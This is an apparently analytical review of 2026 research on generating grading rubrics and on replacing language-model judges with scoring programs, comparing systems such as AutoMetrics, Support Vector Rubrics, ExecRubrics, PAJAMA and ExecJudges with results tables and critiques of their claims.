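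Stronger models had not closed the gap on *RubricBench* when researchers last measured it. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 60.3% for GPT-5.4 using rubrics it wrote itself, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, so the gap may have narrowed since. The newest models may also be better at noticing impossible requests, which would fix some of the worst failures.

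### Expert rubrics as a yardstick

Most of these comparisons count any generated criterion that doesn't match the expert's rubric as an error. Zhang et al. and Dhole both call such criteria hallucinations. But some may be valid requirements that the expert left out, especially in *RubricBench*, where the reviewer removed any criterion that only one annotator had thought of.

Expert rubrics also contain mistakes. The physicians' rubric for the woman in labour gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour, but deducts 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. The physicians may have had two different techniques in mind, but a judge could easily apply both criteria to the same sentence.

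*Rubricon* excluded an entire chemistry section from one collection because its expert criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. It also found that the human-written answers in HealthBench didn't score highly under the physicians' rubrics. Either the answers are mediocre or the rubrics reward the wrong things. If the rubrics do, a generated rubric that copied them perfectly would too.

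Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar grades either. In Dhole's experiments, training Qwen3-14B on physicians' rubrics made its criteria share more words and phrases with theirs than random examples did, but the resulting scores correlated slightly less with the physicians' rubrics (0.457 versus 0.466).

Comparing rankings avoids the problem of wording, but the results are hard to interpret without knowing how well two experts' rubrics would agree. Rubricon's correlation of 0.428 would be poor if two experts' rubrics typically correlated at 0.9, but close to the best anyone could expect if they correlated at 0.5. People can also disagree about whether a response meets a fixed rubric. When people without the relevant expertise regraded 367 criteria from one of the collections, they agreed with the experts on 64%, while GPT-5 mini agreed on 72.5%.

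## Tests of criteria drawn from graded examples

If a developer has marked some outputs good and others bad, a model can compare them and look for the criteria behind the marks. However, good and bad outputs differ in many ways, and most of the differences have nothing to do with the developer's reasons.

### Asking what separates good outputs from bad ones

The simplest procedure is to show a model some high-scoring and low-scoring outputs and ask what distinguishes them. Given ten good film notes and ten bad ones, the model might reply that the good notes mention a particular scene and that the bad ones begin with the film's title. Either difference could become a criterion, but only the first seems like something a viewer would care about.

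*SibylSense* (2026), a system for learning rubrics, uses a prompt of this kind as a baseline. The prompt contains several pairs of good and bad responses and an instruction to find differences that recur across the pairs. This helps exclude accidental differences, which are less likely to appear in every pair.

Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, add a statistical step. A model proposes many measures, each of which gives an output a number rather than a pass or fail, and a regression then finds which ones predict human scores. They compared eight ways of producing a measure:

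| Method | How it scores an output |
|---|---|
| Generated code | A model names differences between high- and low-scoring outputs and writes Python functions to measure them |
| Single criterion | A judge scores one such difference from 1 to 5 |
| Rubric | A judge scores one difference using written descriptions of all five scores |
| Rubric with Prometheus | Prometheus, a model trained for judging, applies a five-level rubric |
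| G-Eval | A judge follows generated steps, and its score is an average of 1 to 5, weighted by the probability it assigns to each |
| Examples | A judge sees outputs with their human scores before scoring a new one |
| Prompt optimization | A program called MIPROv2 rewrites the judge's prompt to fit the human scores |
| Fine-tuning | ModernBERT, a small language model, learns to predict the human scores directly |

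AutoMetrics tests each generated function on a sample and has a model repair it once if it crashes. This check wouldn't catch a function that runs but measures the wrong thing, such as SPADE's search for the word "unrelated".

### Choosing and weighting the measures

By default, AutoMetrics generates 17 measures: ten single criteria, five rubrics, one judge with examples and one judge with an optimized prompt. It can also draw on a bank of 48 published measures. A search step selects at most 30 of these candidates, and AutoMetrics then scores the graded outputs with them.

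The regression method is partial least squares. AutoMetrics first rescales every measure to the same mean and spread. If X holds the rescaled scores and y the human ones, it looks for the weights w, with a total length of 1, that maximise this quantity:

```
cov(Xw, y)²
```

In the version AutoMetrics uses, each measure's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the human scores. Three measures with correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 would get weights in the ratio 6:5:1. AutoMetrics keeps the five measures with the largest weights, ignoring sign, and refits the model. It then drops any generated measure with a negative weight, because a higher score on these measures is supposed to mean a better output.

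This is more stable than ordinary regression when there are many overlapping measures and few grades. But when two measures capture the same thing, it gives both full weight. For travel plans, the five selected measures included "Cultural and Local Integration" and "Cultural and Local Experiences", with weights of 0.196 and 0.193.

Ryan and colleagues varied the number of grades given to AutoMetrics from 5 to 640 on three tasks, and performance levelled off at about 80. With fewer than 80 grades, AutoMetrics uses only generated measures by default, because some of the published ones could match a small number of human grades by luck.

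### AutoMetrics on five tasks

Ryan and colleagues report Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It is roughly the share of output pairs that two sets of scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The comparison judge had the same instructions as the human graders.

| Task | Judge alone, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | Judge alone, GPT-4o mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o mini |
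|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.294 | 0.316 | 0.272 | 0.321 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.259 | 0.324 |
| Product descriptions | 0.272 | 0.382 | 0.161 | 0.334 |
| Code completion | 0.025 | 0.145 | 0.069 | 0.160 |
| Travel plans | 0.276 | 0.365 | 0.199 | −0.034 |

AutoMetrics helped a lot on the product descriptions, which come from the EvalGen study. The abstract's figure of "up to 33.4%" doesn't match the results, where the increase with Qwen3-32B, from 0.272 to 0.382, is about 40%.

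Ryan and colleagues' claim that AutoMetrics beats every alternative on all five tasks is true with Qwen3-32B, but with GPT-4o mini, AutoMetrics' scores for travel plans were unrelated to people's ratings. All the results for that task are very uncertain because there were only 72 travel plans, 37 of them for training. The correlations are also modest. For simplified sentences, the correlation of 0.316 means that about 66% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

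A test of whether generated measures are useful had better results. Ryan and colleagues generated measures from an airline-booking agent's conversations and used them to improve its prompt, and the agent's success rate on new tasks rose from 60% to 72%. Using the true record of success and failure instead raised it to 68%, but the difference between the two methods is within the margin of error.

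### Where code beat judges

The comparison of all eight methods covered 31 sets of ratings, though two sets have identical results, presumably by mistake. The most informative come from HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot responses that people rated separately for five qualities. These are the values of τ with Qwen3-32B:

| Rating | Generated code | Judge, single criterion | Judge with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
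| Verbosity | 0.290 | 0.193 | 0.406 |
| Complexity | 0.223 | 0.149 | 0.221 |
| Coherence | 0.029 | 0.229 | 0.297 |
| Correctness | 0.068 | 0.356 | 0.392 |
| Helpfulness | 0.066 | 0.333 | 0.407 |
| Average of all 31 sets | 0.159 | 0.281 | 0.323 |

Ryan and colleagues class five of the methods, including code, as cheap. Code was the best of these on only four of the 31 sets: the two HelpSteer ratings above, complexity in a later version of HelpSteer, and one rating of a travel-planning agent. Verbosity and complexity probably depend partly on word counts and sentence length, which code measures exactly.

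Even on verbosity, the judge with examples did much better than code. People usually call a response verbose when it is longer than the question needed, and a word count can't measure that.

AutoMetrics' default set has no generated code, so the results by task don't show whether including some would help. Some of the selected measures seem suited to code. In one measure for simplified sentences, a judge assesses readability with standard formulas such as the Flesch-Kincaid grade level. A short program could calculate that formula, since it uses only counts of words, sentences and syllables.

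### Contrasting a preferred response with a rejected one

Many collections record only which of two responses someone preferred. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a model the prompt and both responses and ask it for two kinds of criteria. "Hard rules" are requirements stated in the prompt, and "principles" are more general qualities, such as sound reasoning. In *CDRRM* (2026), a model first profiles each response separately, then writes a rubric that explains the difference between the profiles.

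Both methods then have a model use each new rubric to choose between the same two responses, and keep the rubric only if the choice matches the human preference. This removes some bad rubrics, but a rubric unrelated to the preference still has a 50% chance of passing. A rubric based on an accidental difference between the responses passes easily. For example, if the preferred film note happens to be shorter, "the note is brief" leads to the right choice.

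*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines criteria from many pairs of responses into one reusable rubric. For each pair, Qwen3-32B proposes criteria and revises them up to ten times, stopping once a judge using them picks the preferred response. A selection step then removes repetition from the pooled criteria.

The selection step represents each criterion as a vector of its meaning and chooses criteria that point in different directions. For a set R of criteria whose vectors form the columns of E, it calculates a quantity called the coding rate, with ε = 0.5:

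```
C = ½ log det( I + EᵀE / (ε² · |R|) )
```

With vectors of length 1 and natural logarithms, one criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding a completely unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. At each step, the system adds the criterion that increases the rate most, until the gains run out.

This happened after 70 pairs and about 60 criteria. The system grouped the criteria under five headings, including factual accuracy, compliance with requirements, and clarity. With this rubric, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of choosing the better response, rose from 74.4% to 80.9%. A Skywork scoring model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, reached 78.2%, though another Skywork model of about the same size reached 86.5%.

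When Qwen3-32B was the judge, the learned rubric scored 82.3% on RewardBench 2, slightly below the 83.2% for a general-purpose prompt written by people. Over four test collections, the learned rubric averaged higher, at 86.3% compared with 82.9%.

The system scored about the same whichever pairs it learned from. Across five runs with different samples, the standard deviation on RewardBench 2 was only 0.35 points. The system therefore seems to find criteria that suit most chatbot responses, which is useful for a general judge but less so for a company with unusual requirements. Each of the five headings was weak on its own, matching the human preference only 59% to 68% of the time when it favoured a response.

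Showing Qwen3-8B five graded pairs without extracting any criteria lowered its accuracy from 74.4% to 72.6%. In AutoMetrics, by contrast, the judge with examples had the best average. Its examples were probably much more relevant, because AutoMetrics took them from the task it was grading and kept the best of five sets.

### Support pairs

In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun and colleagues focus on pairs of responses that the current criteria rank incorrectly or only narrowly rank correctly. They started with 36,591 pairs from HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer. For each pair, they had the open model GPT-OSS-120B propose 2 to 6 criteria that the preferred response met better than the rejected one, and they put all the criteria into a shared bank.

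A judge compares two responses on each criterion by giving both a pass or fail and saying which is better. A response gains 1 point if it alone passes and loses 1 if only the other passes. The better response on that criterion gets another 0.25. If zᵢ is the result for criterion i, from the preferred response's side, then:

- margin = the sum over criteria of (relevance to the prompt × overall weight × zᵢ)

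The system learns the relevance and the weights from the preference pairs. A support pair is a preference pair whose margin is at most 0.2. The name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends only on the examples closest to it.

Suppose relevance times weight is 0.5 for "keeps to what the user asked for" and 0.3 for "names the genre". If only the preferred film note passes the first criterion, it scores 1.25 on that criterion. If both notes pass the second but the rejected one is slightly better, the preferred note scores −0.25. The result is a comfortable margin of 0.5 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.55. If both notes pass both criteria, with the preferred note slightly better on the first and the rejected note slightly better on the second, the margin is only 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.05. The system still ranks the pair correctly, but the small margin makes it a support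 pair.

For each support pair, a model writes another response that looks plausible but has a real fault. The system picks the bad response with the smallest margin and asks for new criteria that separate it from the good one. For example, a note that credits an actor who isn't in the film could lead to a criterion about correct casts. The system then removes weak and duplicate criteria and fits the weights again. After three rounds, the bank held 1,024 criteria. The system picks the six most important for each new prompt.

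On *RubricBench*, the collection of difficult pairs with human rubrics, GPT-OSS-120B scored 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself, 82.8% with the bank and 83.1% with the human rubrics. The bank closed 23.8 points of the 24.1-point gap between self-written and human rubrics. Accuracy fell to 77.6% when the system used all pairs instead of support pairs to find new criteria, to 79.0% without the deliberately bad responses, and to 73.5% when the prompt asked for what makes a good response rather than what separates the two responses.

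This is impressive, but the result seems to depend mostly on one criterion per prompt. Using only the top criterion for each prompt gave 81.5%, while giving all six equal weight gave 64.3%. The system also made little use of specialized criteria. The bank's 159 code criteria account for only 32 of about 45,700 selections on *RubricBench*. Perhaps a few general criteria, such as keeping to the request, suit a test in which many of the worse responses are padded.

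The advantage almost disappeared on three more ordinary collections, where the judge averaged 87.2% with the bank and 87.0% without a rubric. Accuracy on following precise instructions rose from 67.5% to 81.9%, but accuracy on one set of safety questions fell from 91.4% to 82.8%.

### Rules and failures missing from the examples

Graded examples may fit several rules, and a model can easily pick the wrong one. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about training models to score short answers by school pupils and students, but it also compares human-written rubrics with generated ones. GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each score level from the question, a reference answer and up to ten graded answers per level, without the graders' guidelines.

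In one German task, pupils write scientific questions about the colours and patterns of guppies. The human rubric gives the top mark for at least two questions about variation between individuals and sexes, and the middle mark for one. The generated rubric's top level instead requires "several" precise questions and a deep understanding of ideas such as genetic variation. A pupil who wrote two short, valid questions could lose a mark for not sounding knowledgeable enough.

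The researchers then trained scoring models with each kind of rubric. On the German collection, models trained with the generated rubrics did worse in seven of eight comparisons, and the average macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the score levels) fell from 64.9 to 63.2. On an English collection, the average barely changed. In their English example, about an acid rain experiment, the generated rubric does keep the human rubric's count of missing details.

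The small drop probably understates the problem for judges that rely entirely on a rubric, because the scoring models tested also learned from thousands of graded answers. But the German test used new questions, and the graded examples came from the training set, so some of the generated rubrics may have had no graded answers to draw on.

Criteria drawn from examples also miss failures that don't occur in those examples. Only 33 of the 1,024 criteria in the *Support Vector Rubrics* bank concern safety, because few of the HelpSteer3 pairs do. Of the 159 code criteria, 118 concern format. The bank has no criterion for whether a response did the task. When a user asked the model to polish a self-introduction, the bank favoured a neat list of suggestions over the revised text.

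Writing bad outputs on purpose, as Sun and colleagues did, fills some of these gaps, but only for faults that a model proposes. A film service that has never seen a note mention a user's ethnicity should add a rule against doing so to the rubric by hand.

### Accidental differences

A model that learns from a few examples can mistake their details for requirements. AutoMetrics' rubric for travel plans mentions snow monkeys, winter illuminations in Sapporo, and eating at KFC for Christmas, all apparently from plans for trips to Japan. These appear only as illustrations, but they could still confuse a judge grading a plan for Hawaii. A plan also needs at least three links to get the top score.

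Grades held back for testing are a safeguard here too, but they should come from new prompts, not just new outputs. For the airline agent, Ryan and colleagues ran 25 tasks eight times each, so randomly splitting the 200 conversations would have put near-copies in both sets. Two of the five measures AutoMetrics selected had negative weights, and Ryan and colleagues warn that measures from so few tasks can reflect quirks of the data.

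Another safeguard is to keep a criterion only if a large enough share of the examples meet it, as *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) does with each user's past examples. This removes one-off details, but not coincidental features shared by the whole sample. If every film note the developer liked was also short, a criterion requiring brevity would pass both this test and a test on held-out grades from the same source.

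Length therefore needs its own test. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) uses pairs in which the better response is always concise, while the worse one is concise, longer, or longer with Markdown formatting. Accuracy generally fell when the worse response was longer or more heavily formatted, especially on chat and safety questions. The drop was smaller when the rubric writer compared alternative responses.

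A developer can run a similar test with no new grades by having a model damage some outputs and reword others without changing their quality. Scores should fall for the damaged outputs and stay about the same for the reworded ones. AutoMetrics gave lower scores to between 81% and 98% of damaged outputs, depending on the task.

### One mark for several faults

Suppose every film note that a developer marked bad is over 100 words and mentions the user's ethnicity. A length criterion and a privacy criterion then explain the marks equally well, and neither more notes of the same kind nor a better regression can separate them. To separate them, the developer needs to grade a long note that respects privacy or a short one that mentions ethnicity, or to give separate grades for the two criteria.

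Grading each criterion separately also shows which kind of check suits it. HelpSteer's graders rated verbosity separately from helpfulness, which showed that code checks do well on verbosity. If they had rated only helpfulness, where code checks had a correlation of 0.066, the checks would have looked almost useless.

Grading every criterion takes time, so a short written reason is a sensible compromise. A reason such as "too long" rules out many of the differences a model might otherwise propose. AutoMetrics works from marks without reasons, so its results don't show how much reasons would help. A reason may mention only the first fault the grader noticed, so a note marked "too long" may also mishandle the user's privacy.

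## Tests of programs that replace a language-model judge

Each function that AutoMetrics generated measured a single difference between outputs. In three other projects, a model writes programs meant to replace a judge entirely. Writing such a program takes a few model calls, but the program can then grade any number of outputs without further calls. Like any code check, it is repeatable and people can read it.

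### Cogency as a points system

Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, start with criteria in plain language and have a model turn each one into a scoring function. Adding up the functions' scores gives a total for each response, and the response with the higher total wins. One criterion is cogency, which is roughly whether an argument's premises support its conclusion. GPT-5.5 turned it into this points system, with a maximum of 10:

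| What the code looks for | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 40 words | +1 |
| A conclusion, such as "therefore" or "should" | +2, or −2 if there is none |
| Premises, such as "because" or "study" | +2 for two signs, +1 for one, −1.5 for none |
| Logical links, such as "because" or "thus" | +2 for two, +1 for one |
| Evidence, such as "data" or "survey" | +1 |
| A contrast, such as "however" | +1 |
| At least 35% of the question's longer words | +1, or −2 if there are fewer |
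| "Because" twice in quick succession, in a repetitive text | −2 |

The code doesn't test whether the premises support the conclusion. Forty words of nonsense would score 10 out of 10 if they included "because", "therefore", "study" and "however" and repeated the main words of the question. The code also matches strings inside longer words, like the naive genre check that found "war" in "award". "Distribute" counts as a contrast because it contains "but", and "person" counts as a conclusion because it contains "so".

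Testing would show whether a crude system like this can still pick the better of two arguments most of the time. It could, since people who argue well usually give reasons and mention objections.

### ExecRubrics against a judge

Dhole and colleagues tested the programs on pairs of responses from HealthBench, HelpSteer and ArgQuality (a collection of written arguments). In each pair, one response is supposed to be better. Three models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) each wrote three programs per collection: one in plain Python, one using two popular language-processing libraries, and one using a wider set of text tools. A program's score is the share of pairs in which it ranked the supposedly better response higher, so guessing would give 0.5.

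| | HealthBench | ArgQuality | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 255 | 94 | 300 |
| Qwen3-30B judging with the written criteria | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Best of the nine programs | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Average of the nine programs | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.5 choosing directly | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

A different program variant scored best on each of the three collections, and a developer without labelled pairs to test the variants on could not tell which one to use. The variant with the most even scores, GPT-5.5 with the popular libraries, scored 0.52, 0.80 and 0.74.

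The judge in the second row is also a weak baseline. Qwen3-30B is a fairly small open model, and it could answer only yes or no on each criterion. This produced ties, which count as mistakes, on 8 of the 94 argument pairs. The even smaller Qwen3-14B's accuracy on ArgQuality rose from 0.65 to 0.90 when it scored each criterion from 1 to 10 instead of answering yes or no. The best program got only about one more pair right, so much of the programs' lead on arguments seems to come from limiting the judge to yes-or-no answers.

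On HealthBench the programs did no better than guessing. Even the best score, 0.53, has a margin of error of about six points either way. The programs used five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, instead of the physicians' detailed rubric for each question. But the test itself is questionable. It assumes that a physician's response always beats one that a model wrote to fit the wrong rubric, although *Rubricon* found that the physicians' responses don't score highly under the physicians' own rubrics. GPT-5.5 agreed with this assumption on only 64% of pairs. (It had to judge all the pairs from a single file, which may have lowered its scores on all three collections.)

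The advertised 192-fold speed-up is for Gemini's plain Python programs, which took 0.009 seconds per pair, compared with 1.7 seconds for the judge. The variant that scored 0.91 on arguments was about 13 times as fast as the judge, and the even-handed GPT-5.5 variant was only 2.6 times as fast.

### A committee of programs

Combining several unreliable programs might reduce the effect of their individual mistakes. Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025), in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o write 52 programs and combined their votes in a system called PAJAMA. Some programs called small language models to check facts or detect hate speech, so the system wasn't pure code. Models trained on its verdicts mostly did worse than models trained on a language-model judge's verdicts.

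Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, rebuilt the system without the small models. It now works in five steps:

1. **Write.** Claude Opus 4.6 writes 80 programs. Each one scores a response on one of ten general rubrics, such as relevance, readability or density of evidence. The prompt includes ten labelled pairs from the dataset, and a filter removes near-copies.
2. **Calibrate.** PAJAMA rescales each program's scores to run from 0 to 1, then compares the two responses. If the difference is below a threshold, the program abstains. The system picks the threshold, between 0 and 0.14, that makes the program most accurate on 500 labelled pairs (170 for one dataset, MultiPref).
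3. **Select.** PAJAMA drops programs that are right less than half the time on the labelled pairs and keeps the best of the rest. This leaves between 8 and 21, depending on the dataset.
4. **Vote.** The remaining programs vote, and more reliable programs get more weight.
5. **Escalate.** If the vote is close or every program abstains, a language-model judge can decide.

PAJAMA weights the programs' votes using Snorkel, a tool that estimates each program's accuracy from how often the programs agree with one another. Suppose one program is right 80% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, and the first picks response A while the others pick B. If their errors are independent, each vote should be weighted by ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the program's accuracy. The weights are 1.39, 0.41 and 0.41, so A wins by 1.39 to 0.81. The probability that A is better is 64%, which might be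 low enough to send the pair to a judge.

The independence assumption is optimistic because if five programs all reward length in slightly different ways, they will often agree and look more accurate than they are. The ten rubrics reduce this problem by making the programs more varied. When Huang and colleagues removed the rubrics from the prompt, only 6 to 8 programs remained, and accuracy fell from 81% to 67% on the JudgeLM dataset but rose by one point on the PandaLM dataset.

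### PAJAMA against larger judges

PAJAMA averaged 78.11% over five datasets, compared with 85.72% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-4.1 scored higher, at 87.68%, although Huang and colleagues call GPT-5 Thinking the strongest proprietary judge they tested. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model from 2024, scored about the same as GPT-4.1, at 87.77%.

The average weights each dataset by its number of pairs, which hides large differences between them:

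| Dataset | Who labelled the test pairs | Pairs | PAJAMA | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 5,000 | 81.1% | 95.1% | 97.3% |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 5,000 | 88.8% | 96.4% | 97.5% |
| Preference-700K | People and models | 5,000 | 67.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |
| MultiPref | People | 1,700 | 72.2% | 68.4% | 75.6% |
| PandaLM | People | 894 | 70.4% | 82.6% | 79.9% |

GPT-4 labeled more than half of the pairs, so the average largely measures how well each judge predicts GPT-4's preferences. GPT-4.1 may have an unfair advantage on those pairs. JudgeLM's developers report that GPT-4's labels match human grades over 90% of the time, so the GPT-4-labeled datasets have some value, but the human labels are more informative. PAJAMA was right about 70% to 72% of the time on the human-labeled pairs. It beat GPT-5 Thinking on MultiPref and lost to it by 12 points on PandaLM.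 Huang and colleagues left out pairs on which annotators tied or strongly disagreed, so all these figures are for relatively clear cases.

PAJAMA may also need more labelled pairs than the paper suggests. Huang and colleagues conclude that a few dozen are enough, because accuracy barely changed when they fitted the voting weights to 5% of the validation set. But they still used programs chosen with the full set. Picking the best 15 of 80 programs using only a few dozen pairs would be much less reliable.

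### Sending close votes to a judge

The last step works well when the judge is weak. These are the results when PAJAMA decided about 58% of the pairs and sent the other 42% to a judge:

| Judge | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with PAJAMA | Pairs per second, alone | Pairs per second, with PAJAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 75.0% | 79.7% | 16 | 37 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 81.6% | 82.2% | 16 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.7% | 84.8% | 9 | 20 |

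OLMo-2 7B and the programs were each right on less than 79% of the pairs, but together they were more accurate than either alone. The programs are most accurate when they agree with each other, and the judge decides many of the pairs on which they disagree.

When combined with a strong judge, PAJAMA saves time but is less accurate than the judge alone. Sometimes most of the programs agree on the wrong response, so PAJAMA doesn't send that pair to the judge. Even when it sent 81% of the pairs to the judge, Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy was 86.9%, slightly below the judge alone.

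A close vote is still a useful sign that a pair should go to the judge. Choosing pairs this way worked better than choosing them at random or by length, and about as well as using a trained model that needed nearly 79,000 labelled examples.

### A separate program for every question

ExecRubrics and PAJAMA write programs for a whole dataset, so the same code might have to grade both a poem and an answer to a tax question. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) have a model write new programs for each question. Their system, ExecJudges, grades how relevant documents are to a search query, which otherwise requires human assessors or a language-model judge to assess each document separately.

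One of the queries is "when was the salvation army founded". Claude Opus 5.5 gets the query, the assessors' official guidelines, some graded passages for other queries, and a few ungraded ones for this query. It then writes a program that answers four yes/no questions about each passage: whether it is on the subject, whether it contains some answer, whether it contains an exact answer, and whether it is mainly about the query. A fixed rule outside the program turns the answers into a grade:

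- 0 if the passage is not on the subject
- 1 if it is on the subject but has no answer
- 3 if it has an exact answer and is mainly about the query
- 2 otherwise

The program for this query looks for the words "Salvation Army", then for a sentence about founding that includes 1865 or 1878. Opus evidently drew these dates from its training and wrote them into the code. To decide whether a passage is mainly about the query, the program estimates how much of the passage is unrelated to it.

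Opus writes three programs per query in this way, and ExecJudges averages their grades and rounds down. All three programs gave the top grade, 3, to a passage about William Booth founding the Salvation Army in London in 1865. A second passage gives 1878 as the year the name came into use but doesn't give the founding date. The programs graded it 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67, which rounds down to 0. Human assessors gave the two passages the same grades, 3 and 0.

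Rounding down made sense on the collections Agichtein and colleagues used for development, where single programs tended to grade too high. On TREC-COVID, a collection of articles about the coronavirus, the programs graded too low, so rounding down made the errors worse. Agreement with the assessors there was 0.508, and would have been 0.576 with ordinary rounding.

### ExecJudges on seven collections

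The figures below are values of Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two sets of grades match perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. This version counts a disagreement between grades of 0 and 3 as worse than one between 2 and 3. All seven collections come from TREC, a series of search-engine tests run by the US standards agency NIST. The "DL" collections contain web passages and short queries, and Robust04 has longer documents. The judge is Claude Sonnet 5.5, which graded up to 100 passages at a time.

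| Collection | Programs, no grades | Sonnet, no grades | Programs, 16 grades | Sonnet, 16 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL 2019 | 0.613 | 0.559 | 0.756 | 0.626 |
| DL 2020 | 0.483 | 0.496 | 0.649 | 0.531 |
| DL 2021 | 0.653 | 0.635 | 0.750 | 0.713 |
| DL 2022 | 0.549 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.591 |
| DL 2023 | 0.490 | 0.538 | 0.607 | 0.604 |
| Robust04 | 0.392 | 0.482 | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.508 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.678 |

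Without human grades for the query, the programs were roughly level with Sonnet on the first four collections and behind it on the last three. The abstract emphasises the results for 2019 to 2021, but Agichtein and colleagues developed their prompts on the first two of these collections and changed the method after trying it on the third, so the other collections are a fairer test. On three of those others, they also compared the programs with Sonnet grading one passage at a time. The programs did significantly worse on all three, scoring 0.513 against 0.577 on DL 2022, 0.367 against 0.500 on Robust04, and 0.496 against 0.693 on TREC-COVID.

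A variant called ExecJudges-L adds some human grades for the query to the prompt. It was compared with a Sonnet judge given the same grades. With 16 grades, ExecJudges-L clearly won on the first four collections, tied on DL 2023, and trailed by about 0.05 on the last two. With 64 grades, it stayed ahead on the first four and was still 0.07 behind on TREC-COVID. The graded passages presumably show the writer how the assessors distinguished, say, a 1 from a 2.

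The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because Agichtein and colleagues chose the 16 passages to include every grade, which requires knowing the grades in advance. When they instead used the three passages that best matched the words of the query, agreement barely changed. In one test, the programs did worse with 64 graded passages, very few of them relevant, than with no grades.

Having Opus revise each program after seeing its errors on the 16 graded passages didn't help much either. The error rate on those passages fell from about 10% to between 3% and 4%, but agreement on other passages changed by less than 0.01.

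### What the programs measure

All three systems check for surface features that tend to accompany quality, such as the word "because" in an argument or "1865" in a passage about the Salvation Army. How well this works depends on how strongly those features correlate with what the developer cares about.

A program's checks can track relevance closely. For example, a passage that says when the Salvation Army was founded almost has to contain its name and a year. Such checks work because each program is specific to one query. When Agichtein and colleagues tried a single program for all queries, agreement on the 2019 collection fell from 0.613 to 0.122. Compared with a small trained classifier, the query-specific programs did especially well on queries about named people and things. They did worse on queries that ask for a number or a comparison, such as the difference between a hotel and a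 motel.

A relevant passage may not contain the words a program searches for. For the query "what is cold bridging", all three programs searched for phrases such as "cold bridge" and "thermal bridge". One passage explains that anything in a wall that isn't insulation acts as a bridge for heat and cold. It answers the question without using any of the phrases, so the programs gave it a 0. The assessors and Sonnet both gave it a 2.

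Mistakes like this matter less for ranking whole search engines, because each engine's score is an average over many passages. When the programs used no human grades, their ranking of the engines that took part from 2019 to 2022 had a Kendall's τ of 0.87 to 0.91 with the official ranking. But for the ten best engines in 2022, τ was only 0.24 without human grades and 0.69 with 16 per query. Averaging can't separate engines whose true scores are very close, and developers often want to compare such engines.

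Averaging also doesn't help if a sign favours one competitor. Agichtein and colleagues also graded passages with BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the query words it contains. On the 2019 collection, the resulting ranking had a τ of −0.56 with the official order, so it was closer to the reverse of that order. BM25 gave the best marks to the engines that retrieve passages in much the same way as it does.

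Medical correctness is much harder for a program to check, because a correct answer and a dangerous one can use nearly the same words, as in "take one tablet every eight hours" and "take eight tablets every hour". In ExecRubrics, Claude's function for the accuracy of health responses gives points for phrases such as "according to" and "consult", and for avoiding "guaranteed cure". It treats a response that contains both "safe" and "dangerous" as possibly contradicting itself, although good advice often needs both words. It does not compare doses or diagnoses with a medical source.

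Code can still enforce a particular medical rule if someone writes it down. In an example from Dhole and colleagues, a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, and a program can penalise any response that recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, without a warning. This check is closer to the Salvation Army program than to a general function for accuracy, because its writer knows in advance which words to look for.

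Even in TREC-COVID, articles are judged on relevance, which doesn't require medical correctness. ExecJudges' program for hydroxychloroquine, a drug that doctors tried against Covid-19, gives the top grade only to articles that describe a study. It identifies these by terms such as "randomized" and "in vitro". The program can't assess the quality of the study, but relevance doesn't depend on it.

Formatting can also mislead these programs. When Huang and colleagues added headings, bullet points and emojis to one of two equally good responses, PAJAMA changed its choice in 23% of cases, more than any of the nine language-model judges in the same test. An AI coding agent then removed the programs' bonuses for lists and headings, which lowered the figure to 14%. The ability to delete a specific preference is an advantage of readable code over a language-model judge. However, the repair was incomplete,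 because the decorated response now won 53% of the time, up from 49%.

### Cost and speed

Replacing a language-model judge with programs replaces a cost per output with a cost per program, so the saving depends on the number of outputs and the price of the language model. PAJAMA's 80 programs cost about $7 to write. Huang and colleagues compare this with $364 for having GPT-4 label 20,000 pairs, but GPT-4 is an old and expensive model. Agichtein and colleagues list an October 2026 price of $0.10 per million input tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5. If each pair takes about 1,000 tokens and the judge replies with one letter, Haiku could label all 20,000 pairs for about $2, which is less than the programs cost.

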